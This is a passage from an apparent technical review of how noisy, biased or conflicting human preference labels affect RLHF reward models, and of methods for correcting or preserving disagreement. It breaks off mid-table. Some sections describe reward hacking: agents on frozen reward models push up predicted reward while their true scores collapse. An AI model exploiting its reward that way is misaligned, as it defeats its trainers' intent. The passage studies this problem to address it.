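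The correction is exact only if the allowance matches the labellers' actual error rate. If they flip 10% of their answers, a true difference of 4 comes out as 2.56, which is closer than the uncorrected 2.05 but still too small. If they never flip an answer, 98.2% of the labels favour A, which is more than the 95% the formula can predict, so training keeps increasing the estimated difference. Christiano and colleagues tested several parts of their method by removing them one at a time, but they did not test this allowance, so its contribution is unknown.

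### Adding errors on purpose

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games, using recordings of an expert player as well as comparisons of short clips. In most runs, a program that knew the game's score answered up to 6,800 queries, so the researchers could choose how often it answered wrongly. They report that their human labellers made mistakes on 5% to 10% of queries. In the simulated runs, error rates in this range made little difference on most games but did considerable harm on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a series of rooms and rarely scores. Most pairs of clips from that game contain no points, so few labels provide information about how to score, and a wrong label has few correct ones to outweigh it.

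In robotics, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared six kinds of simulated labeller. Five were unreliable, each departing from perfect answers in one way.

| Simulated labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Mistake | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time, at random |
| Stoc | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
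| Myopic | Gives recent moments more weight, so a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one |
| Equal | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip has enough reward |

The researchers trained two simulated walking robots and a robot arm with two tasks, using two learning methods and ten runs per setting. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip labellers but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot, the harder of the two walking robots to train, labels from Equal and Skip were more useful than those from Oracle, so a labeller who declines to choose may help more than one who always chooses correctly.

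The poor results with Stoc are probably due to too few labels. Stoc follows the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes, so the fitted rewards should be correct with unlimited labels. The same Stoc setting also produces more errors on tasks with smaller rewards. It picks the better clip 98% of the time if the clips' total rewards differ by 4, but only 52% of the time if they differ by 0.1.

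Flipping 10% of labels did little harm on most of the Atari games but often did serious harm in these robot tasks. The experiments also differed in their learning methods and numbers of labels, and the Atari agents had an expert to imitate. An error rate that was harmless in one project may therefore not be safe to accept in another.

A more recent method, described in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), is less affected by flipped labels. It first learns from unlabelled recordings which positions a robot tends to reach after each action. It then uses the labels to identify the wanted behaviour within this description and refine it. When the researchers flipped up to 20% of 2,000 labels, performance on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot declined gradually. Even at 20%, it stayed above that of the strongest competing method. Wrong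 labels may do less damage because the method learns so much before it uses any labels.

Yang and colleagues' method did well with simulated flips, but its results were mixed when real people labeled recordings of a simulated hand manipulating a pen. It scored 89.0 on one set of recordings, against 75.1 for a competitor called DPPO, but 70.2 against 76.3 on the other. The second difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and the researchers suspect that this set had too few recordings for the first stage of training.

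### Randomized labels in a language-model dataset

Afsharrad and colleagues tested random errors in HelpSteer2, whose labels have seven grades, from −3 for "significantly worse" to 3 for "significantly better". They replaced some labels with a grade drawn at random from all seven. If the original label favoured one response, the replacement favours the other three times in seven, is a tie once in seven, and still favours the original three times in seven, though often with the wrong strength.

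They then used two benchmarks to measure how often the reward model scored the better response higher. Guessing should give about 0.5. The second column below assumes that none of the original labels were ties.

| Labels randomized | Labels reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
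| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Randomizing a quarter of the labels lowered one score and left the other unchanged, while randomizing half lowered both. The original human labels (first row) already contain errors, so the table shows the effect of adding more. All the models used the ordinal method that Afsharrad and colleagues propose, and a reward model that learns only from plain choices might react differently.

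Some of the differences may also be due to chance. In a second test, the researchers moved labels up or down by one grade. The RewardBench scores ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 with no clear trend, and the model trained with every label moved scored highest. If scores vary this much without a clear cause, the fall to 0.804 is weak evidence of harm. Scores for single categories vary even more. The model trained entirely on random labels scored 0.668 on reasoning, higher than the 0.619 for the model trained with half of its labels unchanged.

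Afsharrad and colleagues call these one-grade moves "systematic" and conclude that their method is robust to systematic errors. But each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors had no common direction. A one-grade move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The test therefore shows that the method tolerates imprecise grades, but not that it tolerates labellers who keep choosing the wrong response for the same reason.

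### When labellers share a shortcut

The summarizing models of Ziegler and colleagues show that kind of error. The researchers told labellers to penalize inaccurate and repetitive summaries but gave no instruction about copying. After training with 60,000 labels, the models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles.

Labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people. They also liked the output of a simple program that copies the first three sentences of the text. Each percentage below is the share of texts on which most labellers made the choice described.

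| Labellers preferred | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model to human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences to human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| First three sentences to trained model | 55% | 60% |
| Trained model to a similar model that copied much less | 80% | 74% |

The model in the last row learned to imitate human-written summaries before it had the same training from labels. It copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news.

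Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The copying models stated only what the text supported in 26 summaries on Reddit and 29 on news. The model that copied less did so in 11 and 20, because it often swapped names or wrongly combined sentences. The original model sometimes copied by chance, and those summaries were accurate. If labellers chose them for their accuracy, training would have made copying more common even though the labels were correct.

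That doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences even to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues therefore suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying, because this is much faster than checking every claim. They report no interviews or observations that would confirm it. Some of the human-written summaries may also have been poor, since the people who wrote the Reddit posts also wrote their summaries.

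On Reddit, the copying models began a summary with the post's first three words 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "hey" or "so". The original model also skipped such openings, so the copying models may not have learned this from the labels, and the reward model may have done no more than encourage copying.

A shortcut that labellers share acts like a bonus in their rewards. Suppose copying adds 2 points to a summary's apparent quality. A copied summary with a true quality of 0 then seems 1 point better than a paraphrase with a true quality of 1, and 73% of labels favour the copy. Collecting more labels only gives the reward model stronger evidence for the wrong ranking. Training then makes the policy copy more often, so later queries contain more copied summaries, and labellers who use the shortcut keep choosing them.

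Having the same labellers judge the finished model won't reveal the problem, because they use the same shortcut again. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and published samples so that readers could judge the output. The copying models scored lower on an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries than a model trained only to imitate such summaries, with 11.2 against 11.9 on Reddit and 28.7 against 31.1 on news. Labellers still preferred the copying models on 97% of Reddit texts and 80% of news texts. The automatic measure is crude, but a conflict this large is a reason to look at the output.

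Another experiment in the same paper suggests that consistent labels are of little use if they reflect the wrong goal. The researchers trained one model to write happy stories using the scores of a program that had learned to recognize positive product reviews. The program's scores were consistent, but a happy story differs from a positive review. They trained a second model on 5,000 choices by contractors, who agreed with the researchers on fewer than half of four-way queries. Labellers preferred the second model's stories 77% of the time. These labellers came from the same labelling company as the contractors, which favours the second model to some extent.

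### When labellers firmly disagree

A reward model can't distinguish firm disagreement between labellers from a slight preference they all share. If 60% of labellers always choose A and 40% always choose B, the fitted reward difference is 0.41, the same as if every labeller chose A 60% of the time.

In both cases, the trained policy will choose A far more than 60% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues give the formula for the policy that best balances a high reward against the penalty for drifting from the original model:

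$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Suppose the original model gives answers A and B equally often, and $\tau$ is 0.1. Labels that favour A by 60 to 40 give it odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing the reward by 0.1 raises these odds to the tenth power, which is about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A 98% of the time.

When labellers split 60/40 between two answers, the trained policy almost always gives the answer the majority prefers. This does little harm if every labeller has only a slight preference, but if they belong to two firm camps, 40% of them almost always get the answer they reject. Labellers would correct a randomly flipped label if asked, but they would not correct these labels, which match their preferences.

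The outcome also depends on who does the labelling, and a moderate change in the workforce can reverse the model's behaviour even if no individual changes their mind. If the company hires new labellers, of whom 40% want A and 60% want B, the fitted difference becomes −0.41, and the policy gives answer B 98% of the time.

Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the two groups. Someone from a firm camp would always repeat their answer, while someone with a slight preference, answering independently each time, would repeat theirs only 52% of the time.

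### When a label contradicts the task's own score

In games and robotics, researchers usually count a label as a mistake when it disagrees with the task's own score, but a labeller may have good reasons to disagree. Montezuma's Revenge doesn't subtract points for dying, but the labeller for Ibarz and colleagues marked clips down when the character died, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball go past and getting an easy hit when play restarted.

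These labels express a preference, so in that sense they aren't errors. They failed because the agent satisfied them in a way the labeller had not foreseen. Labellers also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, perhaps to encourage exploration, but the agent got stuck repeating the same fruitless movements.

Labels that depart from the true reward can also train a better policy than the true reward does. Christiano and colleagues asked labellers to favour clips in which a simulated four-legged robot was standing upright, and the robot earned a higher true reward than one trained on labels taken directly from the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, labellers rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, so the agent had something to learn from before it managed to pass one. It outscored an agent trained on the game's real points. Counting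 every label that contradicts the true reward as a mistake would therefore misclassify these helpful labels as noise.

This makes it hard to interpret the 5% to 10% mistake rate in the Atari experiments, since Ibarz and colleagues don't explain how they identified mistakes. If they counted every label that contradicted the score, some of those "mistakes" were deliberate. Human labels might also work less well than the program's because people labelled clips about every six hours. The agent took more than a million steps in that time, whereas the program answered after every 100,000 steps.

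Chatbot answers have no built-in score, so any estimate of how many labels are wrong depends on an assumption about who is right. The lowest agreement rate in the three language-model projects that Casper and colleagues examined was 63%. Suppose a company's researchers agree with its labellers at that rate.

- If the researchers are always right, 37% of the labels are wrong.
- If both groups are equally accurate on every query and err independently, about 25% are wrong.
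- If each group correctly applies its own standard, none are wrong.

This matters for a dataset such as HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers often disagreed with Anthropic's researchers. Counting the labels that a trained reward model contradicts doesn't avoid the problem, because the count would include minority preferences as errors and miss any shortcut the reward model had learned from the labels.

### How well accuracy predicts the policy

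Researchers usually test a reward model by checking how often it ranks two responses correctly. This accuracy only roughly predicts how good the trained policy will be, because the test uses typical responses, while training pushes the policy toward the responses that the reward model scores highest.

Suppose one response in a thousand contains some odd phrase, and the reward model mistakenly scores these responses 1 point higher than all others. In a test with 1,000 pairs, only about two would contain the phrase, so the mistake would hardly affect accuracy. But by the formula above, with $\tau$ at 0.1, the best policy under this reward model would use the phrase in 96% of its responses. Real training may stop well short of that policy. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that their policies were still far from the best possible after 2 million episodes.

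Ibarz and colleagues observed this kind of exploitation. They took the reward model from the best run on each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not work significantly better on any game than the usual method, in which the reward model kept learning from new labels. It worked much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agents found behaviour that the reward model scored higher and higher while their true scores collapsed. The labels for these reward models came from the program with access to the true score, so labelling mistakes can't have been the cause.

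In the usual method, a labeller could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common, and the researchers found no lasting exploitation. But they sometimes saw the true score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

A reward model can also fit its labels badly and still produce a good policy. On Enduro, the loss of Ibarz and colleagues' reward model was more than four times the lowest possible value. The game awards points continuously according to speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a point, and the program labeling them would prefer the higher-scoring one. The reward model failed to learn many of these tiny differences but learned that crashes are bad, and the agent played better than the human expert. On Qbert, the reward model trained on human labels didn't learn whether covering two tiles in a short clip is better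 than covering one, but its predictions over 1,000 steps matched the true score well.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a mistake. Afsharrad and colleagues compared an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with their own on RewardBench. The ordinary model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, scoring the worse response 3.8 higher on average. Their model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, by an average of 0.5. A large mistake is more dangerous in training because the policy can gain more reward from it. But comparisons don't determine the units of reward, and their method includes a penalty that keeps its reward scale small, so part of the difference in size may only reflect the units. Dividing the mistakes by each model's typical gap between responses would make the two models comparable.

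Neither that comparison nor the experiment with randomized labels trained a chatbot, so it is unknown whether a fall in RewardBench accuracy from 0.843 to 0.757 would make a chatbot's answers noticeably worse.

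## Training with labels that conflict

When labels conflict, developers can ask more people, give some labellers' answers more weight, adjust the loss to account for labelling errors, leave out labels that look wrong, or train a reward model that represents the disagreement. The first four methods assume that each query has one right answer.

### Majority votes

The simplest remedy is to put each query to several people and train on the answer most of them give. If three labellers are each right 84% of the time and err independently, at least two of them will be right on 93% of queries:

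$$0.84^3 + 3 \times 0.84^2 \times 0.16 = 0.93$$

With five labellers, the majority is right on 97% of queries. Three labels cost three times as much as one, but a project can save money by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. This gives the same majority answers with an average of 2.27 labels per query.

The same money could pay for single labels on more queries. On a close pair, a label with a flip rate of $q$ is worth about $(1-2q)^2$ error-free labels, so a budget of 3,000 labels could buy any of the following:

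| Labels per query | Queries covered | Wrong answers | Worth in error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3,000 | 16% | 1,390 |
| Two, plus a third if they disagree | 1,320 | 7% | 980 |
| Three | 1,000 | 7% | 740 |

It is usually better to train a reward model on new queries labelled once each than on repeated labels for the same queries, as long as new queries are easy to produce. Repeated labels make more sense for test questions, where each answer has to be right, and for behaviour that few queries show.

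Voting also discards information, because a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote produce the same label. If 73% of labellers would choose A, 82% of three-person votes go to A, and the fitted reward difference rises from 1 to 1.5. Developers can avoid this by including each of the three labels separately in the loss.

Majority votes don't correct mistakes that labellers share. In the earlier example, where one query in five contained a trap that fools everyone, each labeller was right on 63% of queries. A majority of three would be right on about 70%, and adding more labellers could never raise that above 80%.

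### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives a careful labeller no more weight than a careless one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for combining doctors' conflicting assessments of patients when nobody knows which assessment is right. It needs several labels per query and many answers from each labeller. For two-way choices, it works like this:

1. Take the majority answer to each query as a first guess.
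2. Estimate each labeller's accuracy as the share of their answers that match the guesses.
3. Recalculate how likely each answer is to be right, giving accurate labellers more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

In step 3, an answer from a labeller with accuracy $p$ multiplies the odds in its favour by $p/(1-p)$. Suppose one labeller is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first chooses A and the others choose B, the odds for A are 9 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, so A has an 80% probability of being right, although B won the vote. A majority vote among these three labellers is right 79% of the time, and the weighted answer 90%.

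Accuracy can be estimated without known answers because accurate labellers agree with others more often. If errors are independent, the agreement rate $A_{ij}$ between labellers $i$ and $j$ satisfies:

$$2A_{ij} - 1 \;=\; (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

In the example, the best labeller agrees with each of the others on 58% of queries, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. Solving for the three accuracies from these three agreement rates gives 90%, 60% and 60%. As with two labellers, the reversed accuracies (10%, 40% and 40%) fit equally well, so the method also has to assume that most labellers do better than chance.

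The calculation goes wrong when labellers share a habit. If two of the three always choose the longer answer, they agree on every query, and the method estimates their accuracy at 100%. It will also estimate a low accuracy for a careful labeller with unusual tastes.

### Putting the flip rate into the loss

When each query has only one label, developers can allow for mistakes in the loss. They can put the flip rate $q$ into the predicted probability, as Ibarz and colleagues did with a rate of 5%. Alternatively, they can leave the prediction alone and correct the loss itself:

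$$\ell_{\text{corrected}} \;=\; \frac{(1-q)\,\ell(\text{recorded answer}) \;-\; q\,\ell(\text{opposite answer})}{1-2q}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and the probability $q$ that a label is flipped is 0.1. With the correction, a label for A adds 0.19 to the loss instead of 0.31, and a label for B adds 1.44 instead of 1.31. If the labeller really prefers A, the label is right with probability 0.9, so the average loss is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1.44 = 0.31, the same as the uncorrected loss with no flips.

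Both corrections recover the true reward differences if there are enough labels and the assumed flip rate is right. The next table shows the fitted difference for other assumed flip rates when labellers actually flip 10% of their answers.

| Assumed flip rate | True difference of 1 | True difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 1.42 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 1.65 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 1.44 | No upper limit |

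As with the allowance in the Atari experiments, setting the rate too low leaves the differences between rewards too small, and setting it too high can push the rewards apart without limit.

If the flip rate varies, using the correct average still gives the wrong fitted differences. Suppose labellers never flip their answers on short texts but flip 20% on long ones, and the software uses 10% for everything. A pair with a true difference of 1 then gets a fitted difference of 1.32 if its texts are short and 0.72 if they are long. The policy would gain more from improving its short answers than it should.

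Label smoothing, a more cautious method, records a choice of A as, say, 90% for A and 10% for B. This prevents any single label from having an extreme effect, but it also shrinks the fitted differences further, from 0.78 to 0.61 in the first column.

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on language-model data. They trained reward models on three preference datasets, flipped some of the labels at random, and measured how often each model picked the better response. The table gives the average over five tests. The last row is their own filtering method, Collaborative Reward Modeling.

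| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Smoothed labels (cDPO) | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| Corrected loss (rDPO) | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Collaborative Reward Modeling | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

Smoothing and correcting the loss each gained about two points when 20% of the labels were flipped, but did slightly worse than the ordinary loss when 40% were flipped. When $q$ is 0.4, the corrected loss divides by 0.2, which multiplies every chance imbalance in the labels by five.

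### Leaving out suspicious labels

Filters are meant to find and remove wrong labels. They rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before memorizing exceptions, which means a wrong label tends to have a high loss early in training.

*RIME* applies this to simulated robots. Each time the software updates the reward model, it checks how much probability the model gave to each recorded answer. It trains on labels with a loss below a threshold, reverses labels to which the model gave less than one chance in a thousand, and leaves out the rest for the time being. The threshold is:

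$$\tau_{\text{lower}} \;=\; -\log \rho \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\rho \;+\; \beta s$$

Let $\rho$ be the highest loss among the labels that the software accepted in the last update. If every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$, the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. A wrong answer then has a probability of at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$, so its loss is at least about $-\log \rho + \rho/2$. The threshold adds $\beta s$ to this bound to leave room for correct labels on behaviour that is new to the model. Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. With $\rho = 0.3$ and $s = 0.5$, the software at first leaves out answers that the model gives a probability below 6%, and by the end of training it leaves out those below 16%.

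Such a filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start, when there are still few labels to train it. The robot therefore first explores without labels, earning a reward for reaching unfamiliar positions, and the reward model learns to predict this reward. The researchers call this a warm start.

*RIME* tested its method on six tasks at five label error rates up to 30%. Averaged over the error rates, a robot arm pressed a button in 86% of attempts, against 50% with PEBBLE, the method that *RIME* modifies. A four-legged robot's score rose from 209 to 416, but a running robot did no better than with PEBBLE. The next table shows what each part of the method contributed on two tasks when 30% of the labels were wrong.

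| Version | Walking robot, score | Button press, success |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22% |
| *RIME* without leaving labels out | 492 | 35% |
| *RIME* without the warm start | 457 | 65% |
| *RIME* without reversing labels | 693 | 51% |
| *RIME* | 741 | 80% |

Filtering doesn't remove the need for more labels. With half as many, the full method scored only 493 on walking and pressed the button in 39% of attempts.

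The researchers also asked five students who knew nothing about robotics to teach a hopping robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward formula written by experts, but 100 labels were enough for the robot to learn to do several backflips in a row. As with the Atari labels, some of the conflicting answers may have been reasonable judgments that the formula didn't capture.

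A single reward model that filters its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. If it wrongly favours long answers, correct labels that prefer short answers have a high loss, so it discards them and its bias grows stronger. Collaborative Reward Modeling therefore trains two reward models at once. Before each pass through the data, the software sorts the pairs from easy to hard, using the gap between the two responses' rewards. In each batch, each model then picks the 70% or 80% of pairs with the lowest loss, and the other model trains on them.

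The table shows scores on RewardBench after training on HH-RLHF with 40% of the labels flipped.

| Training method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% |
| One model filters its own data | 67.6% |
| One model, sorted pairs, no filtering | 71.5% |
| Two models filter for each other, no sorting | 72.3% |
| Two models, sorting and filtering | 74.4% |

Sorting the pairs accounts for about seven of the ten points without removing any labels. The full method also gained 11 points when the researchers had flipped no labels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to unreliable labels already in HH-RLHF, but the order of training may explain much of it.

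The share of labels discarded also has to be about right. When 40% of the labels were flipped, discarding 30% worked best, and discarding 10% or 40% scored under 70%. The researchers suggest having experts or a stronger AI model check a random 5% of the labels to estimate the error rate.

### What filters throw away

A high loss means only that the model gave the label a low probability. The label may be a mistake, but it may also be a careful judgment on a hard query or a minority view.

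The filter identifies randomly flipped labels fairly accurately. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, 83% of the pairs in the worst-scoring 40% were flipped ones. Out of 100 pairs, the filter would flag 33 flipped and 7 unflipped ones, and miss 7 flipped ones. Using an ordinary reward model's losses gave 78%, so the second model improves the selection only a little.

The researchers also sorted the original labels by how their loss behaved during training. They called pairs with a steadily low loss "robust", those with a high loss "non-robust", and those whose loss kept changing "ambiguous". They trained reward models on each kind, then used those models to train chatbots. GPT-4 compared the chatbots' answers with reference answers. On helpfulness, the chatbot whose reward model used robust pairs won 41% of comparisons and lost 22%, while the one whose reward model used all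 the data won 32% and lost 25%. The chatbot whose reward model used ambiguous pairs did worst, winning 25% and losing 47%.

This is evidence that discarding hard pairs can improve the average result. But when the researchers read some of the ambiguous pairs, they found several that people would also struggle to decide. Without such pairs, the reward model learns less about close choices, and a single AI judge can't show whether the chatbot now serves some people worse.

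Firm disagreement causes more serious damage. Suppose 70% of labellers always prefer short answers to a kind of question and 30% always prefer long ones. The reward model learns to predict a 70% chance that the short answer is preferred, so each label for a short answer has a loss of 0.36 and each label for a long one has a loss of 1.20. A filter that removes the 30% of labels with the highest loss therefore removes every label for a long answer. The fitted reward difference would have settled at 0.85 without the filter, but it can now grow without limit because the remaining labels are unanimous.

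Filters can also remove the labels that matter most for safety. When a policy learns to exploit its reward model, the reward model scores the exploit highly, so a labeller who rejects it produces a label with a high loss. *RIME* would discard or reverse that label. Its extra tolerance for unfamiliar behaviour reduces this risk, but that tolerance shrinks as training goes on, and exploitation can appear late. Developers could have a person check the discarded labels on the policy's newest behaviour before training continues.

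### When the error rate depends on the query

Labellers make more mistakes on some queries than on others. Two methods from 2026 try to account for this, and both assume that similar responses deserve similar labels. They use single responses marked good or bad, rather than comparisons between responses.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, use a branch of mathematics that finds the cheapest way to match one collection of items to another. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching the label of response $i$ to the prediction for response $j$ is:

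$$C_{ij} \;=\; \|z_i - z_j\|^2 \;+\; \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

The lists of numbers $z_i$ and $z_j$ describe the responses' content, so the first term is small for similar texts. The second term is small if the label $r_i$ fits the prediction $\hat r_j$. If a labeller marks a harmless recipe as dangerous but the model predicts "safe" for all similar recipes, no match makes both terms small. The software only has to match a fixed share of the labels, and it leaves out the ones with the poorest matches. It updates the reward model on the matched labels and repeats the process. The best share to keep was about one minus the error rate.

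Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, keep all the labels and estimate two error rates for each response $x$. $\mu(x)$ is the chance that a labeller marks it bad when it is good, and $\nu(x)$ is the chance of the opposite mistake. These rates can't generally be worked out from unreliable labels alone, so the method also needs some trusted ones, for example from experts. It has three steps:

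1. A small network guesses $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each response.
2. The software uses the guesses to correct each recorded label $r$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, to $(r-\nu)/(1-\mu-\nu)$. It adjusts the network until the corrected labels match the trusted labels on similar responses as closely as possible.
3. It trains the reward model with the corrected loss from above, using each response's own error rates.

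If $\mu$ is 0.1 and $\nu$ is 0.2, a recorded "good" becomes 1.14 and a recorded "bad" becomes −0.29. For a response that is actually good, these values average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, which is the correct label.

In the experiments, 5% of the training labels were trusted, and software flipped some of the others at rates that varied between responses. The table shows how much of the variation in the correct labels each reward model explained. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

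| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss, one error rate for all | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating separate error rates made a large difference on HelpSteer and a smaller one on the other datasets. CleanRM did best on this measure, but several older methods had lower average absolute error on every dataset. Pan and colleagues also trained chatbots using the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models. On one safety benchmark, a chatbot based on Qwen3-8B scored 0.67 with ordinary training and 0.79 with CleanRM.

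SelectiveRM fails if labellers make the same mistake on similar responses. If they reward every summary that copies whole sentences, those labels are consistent with the labels on similar responses and are easy to match. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that errors that resemble a genuine pattern would challenge their assumption. They also tested the method only on datasets in which a separate program flagged 1% to 6% of labels as suspicious, compared with 39% in HH-RLHF.

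CleanRM could correct a shared shortcut if the trusted labellers don't use it, but it treats their view as the truth. *CleanRM* gives an example of a label error in which one response offers practical help and another offers reassurance. It accepts that both are appropriate, but counts a preference for reassurance as an error because the "true" preference is for practical help. If the trusted labellers preferred reassurance, the same method would correct the labels in the other direction. Trusted labels are also expensive, since labelling 5% of a dataset of 100,000 responses takes 5,000 expert judgments.

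### Keeping the disagreement

A reward model can also predict how opinions vary. *Beyond Binary Preferences* did this for the grade of a comparison. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does it for each response, by having a language model give a probability to every rating on a fixed scale. The chance that response $c$ beats response $r$ is the chance that a rating drawn for $c$ is higher than one drawn for $r$:

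$$P(c \succ r) \;=\; \sum_{s} p_c(s) \sum_{s' < s} p_r(s')$$

$p_c(s)$ is the probability that $c$ gets rating $s$. Suppose a plain joke always gets a 3 out of 5, and a rude joke gets a 5 from 60% of people and a 1 from the other 40%. The formula gives the rude joke a 60% chance of beating the plain one. An ordinary reward model would make the same prediction from a reward difference of 0.41, but the ratings also show that people disagree about the rude joke.

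The paper argues that this lets the model represent disagreement between labellers. But comparisons alone can't show which response is divisive. The same 60% would result if everyone gave the rude joke a 3, while 60% of people gave the plain one a 1 and the rest gave it a 5. The researchers add labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for some responses, which limits the possible ratings. Separate ratings from several people would show a split more directly.

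The model based on Qwen2.5-32B averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, an older commercial model used as a judge. These benchmarks test whether a model picks the preferred response, not whether its predicted ratings match real disagreement among raters. Even if the predictions did match, training a policy on the average rating would still discard the information about disagreement.

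MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes what the policy optimizes. It needs many labels from each person, with a record of who gave them. The software sorts labellers into groups, fits a reward model to each group, moves each labeller to the group whose model predicts their answers best, and repeats. It then trains the policy to raise the reward of the group that is worst off:

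$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_g(x,y)\,] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose 60% of people give answer A a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of 0, the other 40% do the reverse, and everyone gives a compromise answer 0.55. A has the highest average reward, 0.6, but the minority gives it 0. Leaving aside the drift penalty, MaxMin-RLHF trains the model to give the compromise. Without the compromise, it would train the model to give A and B equally often, even though more people prefer A.

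The result depends heavily on how labellers are grouped. If careless labellers form their own group, training may sacrifice everyone else's preferences to fit random answers. A very small group can have as much influence as a very large one. The groups' reward scales also have no common unit or zero point, so a group can look worst off only because its reward model outputs lower numbers.

### Whether labellers ought to agree

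Researchers disagree about how much conflict will remain after careful labelling. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that proven labelling methods can minimize the noise in disagreement. Agreement rose to about 95% when Stiennon and colleagues discussed their choices, which gives this view some support. But Kraus and Kroll treat the disagreement that remains as useful information, and they want the data to represent the people who will use the system.

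Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake, because it reflects the variety of human values. They accept that clearer guidelines, training and better interfaces can reduce mistakes. They cite an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 that found disagreement in over 30% of examples and attributed less than a quarter of it purely to error. If that is right, training labellers until they all agree would mostly suppress real differences. They recommend that developers publish each person's labels, since nobody can recover the disagreement from a pooled answer.

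In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what pooling labels leaves out by having 20 Malaysian participants judge chatbot answers to 107 questions on which people's background might affect their views. Each question had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 85 of the questions (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority, so training towards a single winner would lose the other acceptable answers.

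The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure shows that people often accept several answers, but the participants' written reasons are better evidence of why. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model. An ordinary one would still score the second-best answer, although a policy trained with it may rarely give that answer.

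The paper's example of Malaysian independence shows more clearly why better instructions are sometimes not enough. People may answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. An instruction to prefer one date would produce agreement but hide a historically meaningful answer. The disagreement also suggests a way to improve the answer, since a chatbot that explained both dates might satisfy everyone.

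Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to handle conflicting labels depends on why a project asks people for labels. Labellers may be applying the developers' judgment to more cases than the developers can handle themselves. They may be providing evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may represent the public, with authority to decide how the system should behave. The next table applies these roles to four questions and adds the methods that seem to suit each one.

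| Question | Labeller's role | What disagreement means | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply best fits company policy? | Apply the developers' judgment | Someone has misread the policy, or it is unclear | Test questions, clearer instructions, trusted labels |
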